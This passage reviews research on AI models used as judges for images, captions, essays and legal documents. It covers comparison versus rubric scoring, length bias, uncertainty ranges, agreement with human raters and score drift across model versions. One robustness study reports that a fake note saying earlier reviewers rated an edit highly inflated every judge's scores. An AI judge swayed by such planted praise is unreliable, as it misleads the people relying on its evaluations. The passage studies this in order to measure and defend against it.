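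Side-by-side judging is also less accurate on harder material. Qwen3-VL 8B agreed with people 63.6% of the time, and the 32B version 68.0%, on pairs chosen to resemble GenArena's prompts, which include requests for complex edits and for pictures that combine several sources.

#### Attorneys and legal documents

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether people, too, do better with comparisons than with rubrics. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality for 30 tasks typical of large law firms, asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, such as precision and depth of analysis. They deliberately kept the levels fairly close. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one only 69% of the time, whereas other ways of creating the levels had given agreement of up to 90%.

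Then 51 attorneys evaluated the documents. On some tasks, an attorney scored three documents with a rubric written by legal experts. On others, the attorney compared each pair of documents and chose the better one.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality document wins, single judgments | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Adjacent levels in the right order, pooled judgments | 88.3% | 56.7% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooled judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
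| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Yang and colleagues' pooled results combine all the attorneys' judgments on each task, which makes the contrast look larger than it is for one attorney. Each pair of levels on a task had about 17 comparisons. If each comparison had a 66.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 93% of the time.

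Pooling did little for the rubric scores. Averaging can't help if the rubric doesn't reward what makes one document better than another. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, the two documents got the same points. The excellent document got more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of all comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

AI judges showed the same pattern. All eight that Yang and colleagues tested chose the higher-quality document more often when comparing documents than when scoring them with a rubric. GPT-5.4 chose it 59.9% of the time with comparisons and 42.7% with the rubric, which is worse than chance. The rubric's penalties caused much of the problem. GPT-5.4 gave better documents more positive points but also deducted more from them in penalties, and removing the penalties improved the ranking substantially.

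### How much of the preference is for length

Pairwise comparison can make a preference for longer documents look like good judgment. In JudgmentBench, the higher-quality document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so an attorney who simply picked the longer document would have seemed almost perfect.

Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 attorneys repeat 300 comparisons after reversing the difference in length. They kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the lower-quality one to be longer. The excellent documents won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change and 43.7% after it.

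To estimate the effect of length, they assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed:

win rate before = 50% + quality + length

win rate after = 50% + quality − length

Length accounts for 13.3 points of the original advantage over chance (half the difference between the two win rates), or about two-thirds of it. Everything else accounts for the remaining 7.0 points. If the documents were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for the rubric. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 57% comes from a selected set of pairs and the researchers didn't rerun the rubric scores with the lengths reversed.

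Some of the preference for length may be justified. A longer legal memo can cover more exceptions, and the rewritten documents may have gained useful analysis along with the extra words. Still, the 0.908 can't be taken as a measure of only how well comparisons detect quality.

Lin found no similar preference for longer answers when judges scored exam answers with a rubric. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, but their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Most of the questions had an official answer, which limited how many marks extra length could add. A rubric for captions might not have the same effect, because a longer caption can score higher on coverage.

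Nagl raises two other objections to JudgmentBench. The first is that the instructions changed all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are meant to detect those differences. A reader with only a general impression could do well on these documents, so halo would cause little harm. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with mixed strengths and found a similar gap, but only with AI judges. Nagl's second objection is that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so better rubrics might have done better.

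### Order, cost and the missing standard

Li and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, so that the order of the outputs doesn't decide the winner. This doubles the number of calls and doesn't reduce length bias, because the same output is longer in both orders.

Comparing every pair of eight captions in both orders takes 56 calls, while scoring each caption once takes eight. A knockout tournament needs only seven comparisons, or 14 calls, to find a winner, but one wrong judgment can eliminate the best caption.

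For people, comparing every pair of documents is faster than scoring each one with the rubric only when the group is small. At the attorneys' median speeds, three documents take about 6 minutes to compare and 14 minutes to score. With six documents, both methods take about 28 minutes, and with ten, comparing takes 86 minutes and scoring takes 47. Comparing can still save time in larger groups if a study doesn't need every pair.

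Pairwise comparison also doesn't show whether the winner is any good. Schmidt and colleagues' calibration method addresses this problem. Similarly, Nagl's main objection is that a preference alone gives the student no reasons or feedback and can't produce a grade that doesn't depend on the other students.

### Comparing with a rubric

A judge can also compare two outputs with a rubric in the prompt, and two of the tests above did something like this. In the medical study, GPT-4.1 saw both answers together and scored each one on the criteria, which may be partly why it made so few reversals. In Cope and colleagues' exam study, pairwise comparison with the professor's rubric matched grading answers one at a time with the same rubric. That result is reassuring about combining rubrics with comparison, but it gives no reason to pay for the extra calls when answers vary as widely as students' do.

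In Pu and colleagues' tests, adding a rubric to a pairwise comparison helped three judges and hurt two on understanding tasks, and hurt four of the five on generation tasks. They swapped the order of the responses to check for position bias, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. Before using a rubric, a developer should compare the judge's accuracy with and without it.

People can also combine rubrics with pairwise comparison to build test sets. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators wrote the rubrics, and a program or a model scored the answers. The researchers then paired answers whose scores clearly differed and kept only the pairs where a person checked both answers against the rubric and confirmed which was better. This makes the labels more reliable but removes most pairs whose answers are close in quality, so a judge could do well on the set and still be unable to tell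 such answers apart.

A developer could first score all eight captions on accuracy, coverage and focus, drop any with a serious error, and compare only the two or three that remain. Comparing three captions in both orders takes six more calls. The comparison could use the whole rubric or only the criterion that matters most, such as accuracy for a blind reader.

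## How well multimodal judges' scores agree with human ratings

A developer who uses a judge's scores to drop every caption with a serious error relies on the scores themselves, not just on how they rank the captions. Studies differ widely in how closely these scores match human ratings. Much of that variation comes from differences in the task, the range of quality among the outputs, and how people graded them.

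### Three judges on 14 kinds of task

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 5,717 answers from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, each graded from 1 to 5 by one person. The judges matched the human grades about equally often, but their scoring patterns differed.

| | LLaVA-Critic 7B | Phi-4 15B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 32.2% | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Agreement within one point | 75.1% | 76.1% | 70.3% |
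| Pearson correlation | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Average size of error, in points | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Average judge score minus human grade | +0.38 | +0.08 | −0.05 |

Phi-4 has the highest exact agreement with the human grades but the lowest correlation. Kumar and colleagues found that it gave a 4 to about half of all answers, including a third of those that people graded 1. Like the program that always prints a 4, it matches many human grades without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Gemini gave a 1 or a 5 to about 62% of answers. Its errors were larger on average than Phi-4's, but its scores correlated more strongly with the human grades.

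### Putting a range around each score

A score of 4 is more useful if the developer knows how far the human grade is likely to be from it. Conformal prediction is a way to attach a range to each score, so that the range contains the human grade a chosen share of the time, here 90%. The simplest version works like this:

1. People grade a set of outputs that the judge has also scored.
2. On part of this set, a program learns to predict the human grade from the judge's output.
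3. On the rest, the program measures how far each prediction misses the human grade, and sorts the misses by size.
4. It finds the size that about 90% of the misses stay within.
5. For a new output, the range is the prediction plus or minus that size.

Suppose step 3 uses 99 captions and the 90th smallest miss is 1.5 points. A new caption with a predicted grade of 3.4 then gets a range from 1.9 to 4.9. If the new caption is the same sort as the other 99, its miss is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to theirs, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, whatever the errors look like. This guarantee fails if the developer moves to a new kind of output without collecting new human grades.

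In this version every range has the same width. Kumar and colleagues preferred a method whose ranges widen when the judge's output gives little information about the human grade. A small neural network takes the probabilities that the judge gave to the scores 1 to 5 and estimates how likely each point on a fine scale is to be the human grade. The range covers the points whose estimated likelihood passes a cutoff, which is set on human-graded answers as before. They set up the ranges on half of the answers, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with ten random splits.

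The ranges contained the human grade about 90% of the time, as intended, but they were very wide. They averaged 3.05 points for LLaVA-Critic, 3.13 for Phi-4 and 2.85 for Gemini, on a scale that spans only 4 points. When the researchers widened LLaVA-Critic's ranges to end on whole grades, about 69% of them covered the entire scale.

A fixed range from 2 to 5 is 3 points wide and doesn't use the judge's scores, yet it would have contained 89% of the human grades, because people gave few 1s. On average, then, the judges' scores barely narrowed down the human grade. They helped somewhat with answers that people graded 1, all of which the fixed range misses. LLaVA-Critic's ranges (before stretching) contained the human grade for 53% of those answers, which is still far below 90%. The guarantee holds only on average over all answers, and the ranges contained the human grade least often for the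 bad answers that a developer most wants to catch.

Combining the three judges' probabilities produced ranges averaging 3.14 points, wider than with Gemini alone. Setting the cutoff separately for easy, medium and hard tasks worked better, narrowing LLaVA-Critic's stretched ranges on easy tasks from 3.55 points to 2.96.

### Fair ordering with a wide range

The width depended heavily on the task. These are four of the 14 task types, with LLaVA-Critic as the judge:

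| Task | Correlation with human grades | Width of the range, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AesBench (how attractive an image is) | 0.402 | 2.08 |
| WIT (images from Wikipedia) | 0.164 | 2.38 |
| ChartQA (questions about charts) | 0.507 | 3.08 |
| InfographicsVQA (questions about infographics) | 0.411 | 3.50 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude from ChartQA's high correlation and wide range that judges can rank chart answers but can't score them reliably. They recommend pairwise comparison for such tasks.

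The recommendation is sensible, but 0.507 is only good by comparison with the other tasks. If the grades followed a normal distribution, it would mean that the judge put about two-thirds of pairs in the right order. A correlation r also reduces the uncertainty about a grade less than one might expect:

remaining spread = original spread × √(1 − r²)

At r = 0.507, knowing the judge's score reduces the spread in human grades by only 14%. Cutting the spread in half would take a correlation of 0.87. On WIT, where the correlation is 0.164, the reduction is about 1%, so good judging can't explain the narrower range there. The human grades on WIT were probably just closer together. A narrow range can therefore mean either that the judge is accurate or that people gave most of the answers similar grades.

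### How much of the error is in the human grades

One person's grade is a noisy measure of quality, so a judge's agreement with it falls when that person is unusually harsh or generous. In Kumar and colleagues' set of short captions, Polaris, each label is an average over at least three people. On Polaris, LLaVA-Critic's correlation rose from 0.402 to 0.906 and its exact agreement from 32.2% to 80.9%, while its range shrank from 3.05 points to 0.68. Kumar and colleagues attribute the improvement to cleaner labels and a single, well-defined task.

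A standard formula gives an idea of how much the labels alone could explain. If a judge's errors are unrelated to the rater's, then:

correlation with one rater = correlation with the average of many raters × √(correlation between two raters)

If two people's grades on the 14 tasks correlated at 0.5, LLaVA-Critic's correlation of 0.402 would correspond to about 0.57 against the average of many people's grades. For label noise to explain the whole gap between 0.402 and 0.906, two people's grades would have to correlate at only about 0.2. Noise that severe is unlikely across 14 tasks, so part of the gap probably has another cause.

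Polaris is also easier because many of its captions are terrible, and much of the high correlation comes from recognizing them. Kumar and colleagues' results imply that at least 47% of the captions have the lowest label, and LLaVA-Critic gave a 1 to 99.6% of those. It did little to separate good captions from excellent ones, giving a 4 to 64% of the captions labeled 4 and to 64% of those labeled 5. Phi-4, a weak judge, still had a range 3.60 points wide on the Polaris captions it graded, despite the clean labels.

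*Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) gives a smaller but more direct estimate of the effect of noisy labels. Two people compared 350 pairs of images and agreed on 70.6% of them. One image-reading judge matched a single annotator's choice 74.8% of the time, and 82.4% on pairs where the two annotators agreed. A second judge's rates were 71.3% and 76.7%. However, pairs that two people agree on are also easier to judge, and the rates on those pairs come from only 74 and 60 pairs, respectively.

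#### Are judges too kind to bad answers?

In Kumar and colleagues' test, all three judges scored bad answers too high and good answers too low. Noisy human grades would produce this pattern even with a perfect judge. Most people would have given a 2 or 3 to some of the answers that one person graded 1, so a judge that scored those correctly would seem too generous. Similarly, one person overrated some of the answers graded 5, so a correct score for those would seem too harsh.

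The table compares the three judges with a hypothetical perfect judge that always gives the average of many people's grades. The comparison again assumes that two people's grades correlate at 0.5, and it uses the benchmark's average human grade of 3.4.

| Judge | Average error when the human grade is 1 | Average error when the human grade is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge, noisy labels | +1.21 | −0.79 |
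| LLaVA-Critic | +1.73 | −0.74 |
| Phi-4 | +1.98 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.89 | −0.87 |

Grouping the answers by Gemini's scores instead makes the human graders, not Gemini, look too lenient on bad answers. Where Gemini gave a 1, the human grades averaged 2.4, and where it gave a 5, they averaged 4.0. Neither pattern proves a bias, because both appear whenever two sets of grades agree imperfectly.

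The differences between judges are better evidence, because all three were compared against the same labels. Phi-4 scored the answers labeled 1 more than a point higher than Gemini did, and label noise can't explain that gap.

### Why agreement between people is the yardstick

The three judges' low agreement with human ratings is almost the same as the agreement between two people on a subjective task. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), two people rated 150 pairs of critiques of photographs. They gave the same rating 31.8% of the time and were within one point 73.6% of the time, with a correlation of 0.43. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that the judges were as good as people, only that a correlation of 0.4 can be normal between people. Multi-Crit's annotators reached a kappa of 0.72, so a judge with 0.4 there would be far behind them.

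A judge's agreement with people can be fairly compared with people's agreement with each other only if both are measured against individual raters. In *CineMME* (2026), a text-only judge and two experts scored 110 answers about films. The judge's correlations with the two experts were 0.753 and 0.659, an average of 0.71, which is slightly below the 0.752 between the experts. Its correlation with the experts' average score was higher, at 0.758, but an average of two people's scores is less noisy than either person's scores.

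A judge can also agree with people more than they agree with each other. By the formula above, if two people's grades correlate at 0.5, a judge that always gave the average of many people's grades would correlate at 0.71 with each person's. *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests written plans, treats the experts' kappa of 0.43 as the ceiling for a judge, but its judge reached 0.51 on 137 of the items.

A judge can therefore pass the test because the human raters disagree with each other. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) warns about this for its text-only judges. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.59, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.48. The researchers had decided in advance how consistent the experts had to be before any judge could be called adequate. The experts fell short, so the researchers did not conclude whether the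 judges were adequate.

*EverydayBench* (2026), which grades AI agents' digital work, uses GPT-5.4 as the judge on two tasks. On rubric scoring, the harder task for people, the judge's kappa with people was 0.63, compared with 0.64 between people. On checking whether a web page supports a claim, the easier task, the judge's agreement with people was 0.71, compared with 0.81 between people. The judge comes closer to the human figure on rubric scoring partly because people agree less with each other on that task.

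Agreement between judges doesn't show that they agree with people. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the three judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.55, but the best of them reached only 0.30 against the human majority, and the other two reached 0.12 to 0.14. The judges also called far fewer image pairs equal than people did.

### Agreement on each criterion

Separate grades are useful only if each one matches people's view of that quality. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tested this on generated and edited images from 14 models. Three people graded each image from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same criteria using the VIEScore method. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers compared each person's grades, and the judge's, with the average of two other people's grades.

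| Criterion | One person with two others | Judge with two people | Judge's average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.28 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| Content coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| Freedom from artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.24 |

The first two columns are rank correlations. The errors are converted from a 0–1 scale to the original five-point one.

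On three criteria, the judge agreed with people slightly better than a third human rater did. People's individual tastes and lapses of attention also lower their agreement, so this doesn't mean the judge is a better critic than a person. The judge's correlation with people was lowest on content coherence, which people also found hardest to rate.

The exception is artifacts, which are flaws such as garbled text, extra limbs and warped edges. People agreed with each other fairly well about these, but the judge's scores matched their ratings less closely and were about a quarter of a point too lenient. This judge's artifact score is therefore not reliable enough for screening out images with visible defects.

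Other tests of image editing also find the weakest agreement on image quality. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ImageEdit-R1*, had three people score 100 edits using the same instructions as their AI judges. The correlation between human and AI scores was 0.66 for carrying out the request, 0.59 for leaving the rest of the image alone, and 0.43 for image quality. Average scores alone would suggest the opposite, because they were closer on image quality, where people averaged 2.38 out of 3 and the judges 2.41, than on carrying out the request, where people averaged 2.84 out of 4 and the judges 3.43.

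In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), four people scored 200 edits. Gemini 3 Flash's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with theirs on whether the edit followed the reasoning in the instruction. The best judge for visual plausibility, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a correlation of only 0.41, but its scores were closer to the human ones, with an average error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.48 for instruction reasoning. This is probably because most edits looked plausible, so nearly all the scores were high and differed too little to rank reliably.

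Bunched human scores cause the same problem with sound. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for stories told in several media, 73% of the human scores for speech were 7 or 8. Speech also had the weakest agreement among human raters and the weakest rank correlation between their scores and the judges' scores.

#### When all the outputs are good

The *ImagenWorld* results also show lower agreement when outputs are closer in quality. On pictures generated from text alone, the rank correlation between the judge's overall scores and people's was 0.70 to 0.81 for nine of the ten models, but 0.39 for the best model, GPT-Image-1. Its pictures were nearly all good, and their human scores varied less than any other model's. People also agreed less with each other about its pictures, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52, compared with 0.67 to 0.78 for the other nine models.

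A correlation measured across strong and weak models overstates how well a judge will rank eight pictures from one strong model. *OmniVCBench* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.88 between its judge and the average of three people on answers about cell biology. But those answers came from GPT-5.6 and two much weaker models, and everyone ranked the three models in the same order.

Judges' scores correlate more strongly with human ratings when both are averaged over many outputs. *GenPuzzle* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores and people's, calculated from 36 average scores, one for each combination of image model and puzzle category. Averaging largely cancels errors on single pictures, so the result supports using the judge to rank image models but not to choose between two pictures.

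### Whether people use the same rubric

In most of these tests, people and judges used the same criteria. But for the Modality Maturity Index, Patel and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash grade outputs against a rubric, one item at a time, and counted an output as passing only if it satisfied every item. People decided whether each output was correct without seeing the rubric.

The judge and the person agreed on 70.8% of 1,499 outputs. Scott's pi was 0.41. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it assumes that both raters pass outputs at the same rate.

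| Output | Agreement | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.9% | 0.34 |
| Image | 66.5% | 0.28 |
| Audio | 73.6% | 0.45 |
| Video | 74.4% | 0.31 |

Video has the highest raw agreement but a lower pi than audio. The two figures imply that about three-quarters of the video verdicts were the same, either pass or fail, so more of the agreement could be due to chance.

When Patel and colleagues tried looser pass rules, agreement never rose above 73.2%, so the strict rule isn't the main problem. They then read 20 outputs that the person accepted and the judge rejected, and 20 where the reverse happened. In the first group, a few cases were plain errors by the judge, such as counting a title as a paragraph, and a few were matters of taste. Most of the rest were good answers that the rubric's writer hadn't anticipated. In the second group, the judge sometimes got a simple fact wrong, such as the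 length of an audio clip, but most cases were the unfaithful edits described earlier.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about what the rubric covered, not how the judge applied it. It is hard to say how low 0.41 is without knowing how often two people would agree on the same outputs. Some outputs came from another Gemini model, and the judge may have favored them.

Judges agree with people much more closely when both grade with a rubric. In *PrismaCoder* (2026), 20 people and three judges (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5) graded 100 samples of generated Python and HTML work, once with a single overall score and once with a rubric. With the rubric, Krippendorff's alpha between judges and people rose from 0.30–0.51 to 0.86–0.92, and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs, from 0.28–0.44 to 0.64–0.67.

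These are the largest gains from a rubric in any of the tests here. The rubric may have helped everyone judge quality more accurately, but it may instead have made everyone count the same things, whether or not those things matter most to users. A rubric that rewarded only word count would also produce near-perfect agreement. Comparing the judge's rubric scores with people's overall scores would help show which happened.

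### Newer judges

*PixelBench* (2026) comes closer to that test, with a much newer judge. GPT-6 Astra scored 12 pieces of pixel art for each task, one at a time, and the researchers compared the resulting order with the combined ranking of ten people. Kendall's tau was 0.528 with an overall score and 0.544 when they added a rubric suited to the subject and type of task. Ignoring ties, this means the judge put about 76% and 77% of pairs in the same order as the human ranking. The 95% intervals largely overlap (0.484 to 0.572, and 0.506 to 0.581), so the rubric made little difference, if any. The combined ranking of ten people is an unusually good reference, so noisy labels explain less of the remaining error than they would with one rater.

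*VIF-Bench* (2026) tests how well image models follow visual instructions. The judges' average scores on 168 images correlated with human ratings at 0.78 for GPT-5, 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.73 for the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, close to the correlation of 0.80 between human raters.

Narrow questions give the highest agreement. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answers specific questions about a generated image, and a program turns the answers into a pass or fail verdict. These verdicts matched the majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions, or 95.3%. When the researchers asked the model directly, without their method's grounding, it matched people on 80 of 117, or 68.4%. The second set may have been harder, which would explain some of the gap. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.6 changed only 3.3% of the verdicts, so how the questions were asked seems to have mattered more than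 which model answered them.

*KnowVis* (2026) also uses checklist questions, to test whether generated images get facts about the world right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.82, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 reached between 0.71 and 0.75. But when the researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro again with the same settings, its kappa fell to 0.74, so it isn't clearly better than the other two.

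## How stable the scores are when quality has not changed

A caption's score can change even when the caption stays the same. The same judge may give a different score on another run. Another judge, or a newer version of the same one, may score more harshly. An irrelevant detail, such as a border around the image, may also change the score. Each possibility needs its own test, because a judge can repeat its scores exactly and still score far more harshly than people do.

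### Repeating the score

The most detailed evidence on repeated grading and judge harshness comes from text. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026), an independent researcher, pre-registered the main hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. All 12 judges graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, on five criteria worth up to 200 points each. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English student essays that already had grades from two trained raters. Each judge scored each essay three times, without writing any reasoning first.

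The ENEM totals, out of 1,000, varied for several reasons. These are the standard deviations implied by Sunkavalli's figures:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 117 |
| Judge's severity across all essays | 64 |
| Judge's opinion of a particular essay | 59 |
| Repeated runs of one judge on one essay | 43 |

Averaging three runs cuts the run-to-run variation from 43 points to 25. It doesn't correct a judge's overall severity or its tendency to score a particular essay high or low, because both are the same on every run. Turning off the randomness in the judges' output removed 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge, but moved average scores by no more than 9 points.

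So repeating the grading made the scores steadier but not accurate. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's average over three runs was typically off by more than the two trained raters differed from each other. On the fourth set, one judge's error was slightly smaller than the difference between the raters.

### Severity

All 12 judges' scores correlated with the human grades about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56. Their average scores were very different:

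| Judge | Average score minus human grade | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest judge were 219 points apart. That is about 44 points per criterion, which is more than one level because ENEM's levels are 40 points apart. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same proportion would be almost a full point, enough to decide whether many captions pass a threshold of 4. A developer who chose between these judges by correlation would miss this difference.

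Sonnet 4.6 is much harsher than Llama, but we can be less sure that it is too harsh, because the ENEM grades came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the data don't identify the graders. The English essays provide a better human comparison. The two trained raters' averages differed by 1% of the score range or less, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will spread out more than two people, but after allowing for this, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

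A judge's severity also depends on the rubric. When Sunkavalli replaced the five ENEM criteria with a single overall score, some judges became harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human grades. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity, but rewording the English one changed the order considerably. A correction based on overall scores may therefore be wrong for scores on individual criteria.

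Newer judges still differ in strictness. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five text judges checked the same 400 answers about dental hygiene for invented claims. GPT-6.1 Sol raised 39 flags that no other judge raised, while Gemma 4 31B raised two. Without human grades, it isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Sol's extra flags were false alarms or real faults that the other judges missed.

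### When the judge's version changes

Upgrading a judge can change its severity as much as switching to a different model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays:

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

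A school that switched judges from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year and the next would have seen its students' average fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. The direction of such shifts isn't predictable, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and harsher with the next. All the judges ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so changes in the hosting software may have contributed to these shifts.

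Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that new versions would change severity but leave agreement about the same. A developer who tracked agreement would therefore have had some warning. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only 11 judges graded the English essays.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger change in scores at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of the company's text judges, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could be sure the product itself hadn't got worse.

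### Re-scoring a fixed set of graded work

Sunkavalli's remedy is to keep a fixed set of essays with human grades and use it to correct the judge. For captions it would work like this:

1. People grade 30 to 100 captions typical of those the judge will see.
2. The judge grades the same captions, and a program subtracts its average difference from the human grades from all its later scores.
3. After an upgrade, and on a regular schedule, the judge grades the set again. If its scores have shifted, the developer works out a new correction.

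On the ENEM essays, subtracting the average error measured on 10 graded essays lowered the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167. With 100 graded essays, it fell only slightly further, to 160. Most of the error remained because subtracting an average can't correct errors that vary from essay to essay.

With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays when the human grades would have passed them. A correction based on 100 essays greatly reduced the errors, but about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, with 10% of essays wrongly failed and 16% wrongly passed.

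A single correction also assumes that the judge is equally harsh on good and bad work. On two of the English sets, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, and on another set they did the opposite. Noise in the human grades alone can create such a pattern, so Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one rater's grades and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's grades.

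Detecting an upgrade takes fewer essays than correcting for it and requires only the old version's scores, not human grades. A check on 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The exception was Opus, whose average score moved by only 19 points. The score change between versions varied across essays, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair of models. The average change over 20 essays therefore has a standard error of roughly 10 to 23 points, which can make a 19-point shift hard to detect, but not a 133-point shift. Sunkavalli found that reliably detecting the Opus change took about 100 essays.

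These tests of the remedy weren't part of the pre-registered plan, but each used essays that had played no part in setting the correction.

### Halo in the same audit

Sunkavalli also tested whether grading each criterion in a separate call reduces halo. Six inexpensive judges graded 125 essays with all five criteria in one call, and again with one call per criterion. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's criterion scores left after a statistical model accounted for the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each criterion. With separate calls, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges had lower correlations.

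Whether judges show more halo than people is still open. The pre-registered comparison suggested that they might, but it compared judges' scores on Portuguese essays with people's scores on English ones. Sunkavalli then had the judges grade the English essays on the same traits as the trained raters. On one set, the judges' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. These results give no credible evidence that the judges showed more halo than trained people, but they don't establish that the judges showed less, because the people's figures changed a great deal depending on how Sunkavalli fitted the model.

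### Image edits with irrelevant changes

The best test of how multimodal judges respond to irrelevant changes uses edited images. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) took 1,196 edits from existing benchmarks and introduced 13 changes that shouldn't affect how well each edit carries out its instruction. Some altered the image, for example by adding a sticker away from the edited area, while others altered only the prompt or the order of two images. Five judges scored the edits from 1 to 10 on instruction adherence, editing quality and detail preservation.

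The researchers first used three AI models to check that the changes left the requested edit intact. They tested these models on edits they had deliberately blurred or partly undone. One model rarely noticed an undone edit, so its approval is weak evidence that an edit was intact. People also checked 30 examples of each visual change. Only one change, a magnified copy of the edited area in a corner of the image, looked doubtful, and the researchers left it out of their totals.

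The table shows the average change in score for six of the 13. The first number in each cell is the average for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 Plus, and the second is for GPT-4o with the VIEScore rubric.

| Change | Instruction adherence | Editing quality | Detail preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that earlier reviewers rated the edit very highly | +0.37 / +0.45 | +0.49 / +0.48 | +0.41 / +0.30 |
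| Unrelated sticker | −0.88 / −0.63 | −1.15 / −0.82 | −1.34 / −0.45 |
| Word from the instruction printed across the top | −0.56 / −0.17 | −0.85 / −0.55 | −0.60 / −0.21 |
| Red box around the edited area | −0.34 / +0.03 | −0.83 / −0.25 | −0.49 / −0.11 |
| Black border | −0.14 / −0.26 | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.64 / −0.40 |
| 20% more brightness | −0.05 / +0.08 | −0.24 / −0.17 | −0.24 / −0.16 |

The invented praise raised every judge's score on every criterion, although it contained no information about the image. A 20% increase in color saturation had almost no effect on the scores.

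The lower scores for visible additions are harder to interpret because the checks covered only whether the requested edit was intact. A user who asked for a car to be removed would reasonably object to a sticker elsewhere in the picture, so a lower score for detail preservation may be correct. But the sticker also lowered the score for instruction adherence by 0.63 to 1.04 points, depending on the judge, which looks like a halo effect because the car is still gone.

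#### Whether the VIEScore prompt helped

The sticker, the printed word and the red box changed the average scores of GPT-4o with the VIEScore rubric less than those of the other four judges. The invented praise changed them about as much. But when Huang and colleagues measured how far individual scores moved in either direction, this judge was the third most stable of the five, and its correlation with human grades changed the most.

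These results don't show whether the prompt helped, because the researchers used it only with GPT-4o and didn't test that model without it. The judge also saw the instruction while grading all three criteria, whereas VIEScore hides it during perceptual quality grading as a safeguard.

#### Noise and order

When the researchers sent a judge exactly the same request again, Gemini 3.5 Flash's criterion scores moved by well over a point on average, while Kimi K2.5's moved by about 0.2. A one-point change in Gemini's score for a single image may therefore not reflect any change in quality.

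Repeating a request is a poor test of order bias, though. When the judges compared two edits, Qwen3.5 Plus reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when the request was repeated exactly and 60.9% when the two images swapped places. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 1.2% and 45.5%.

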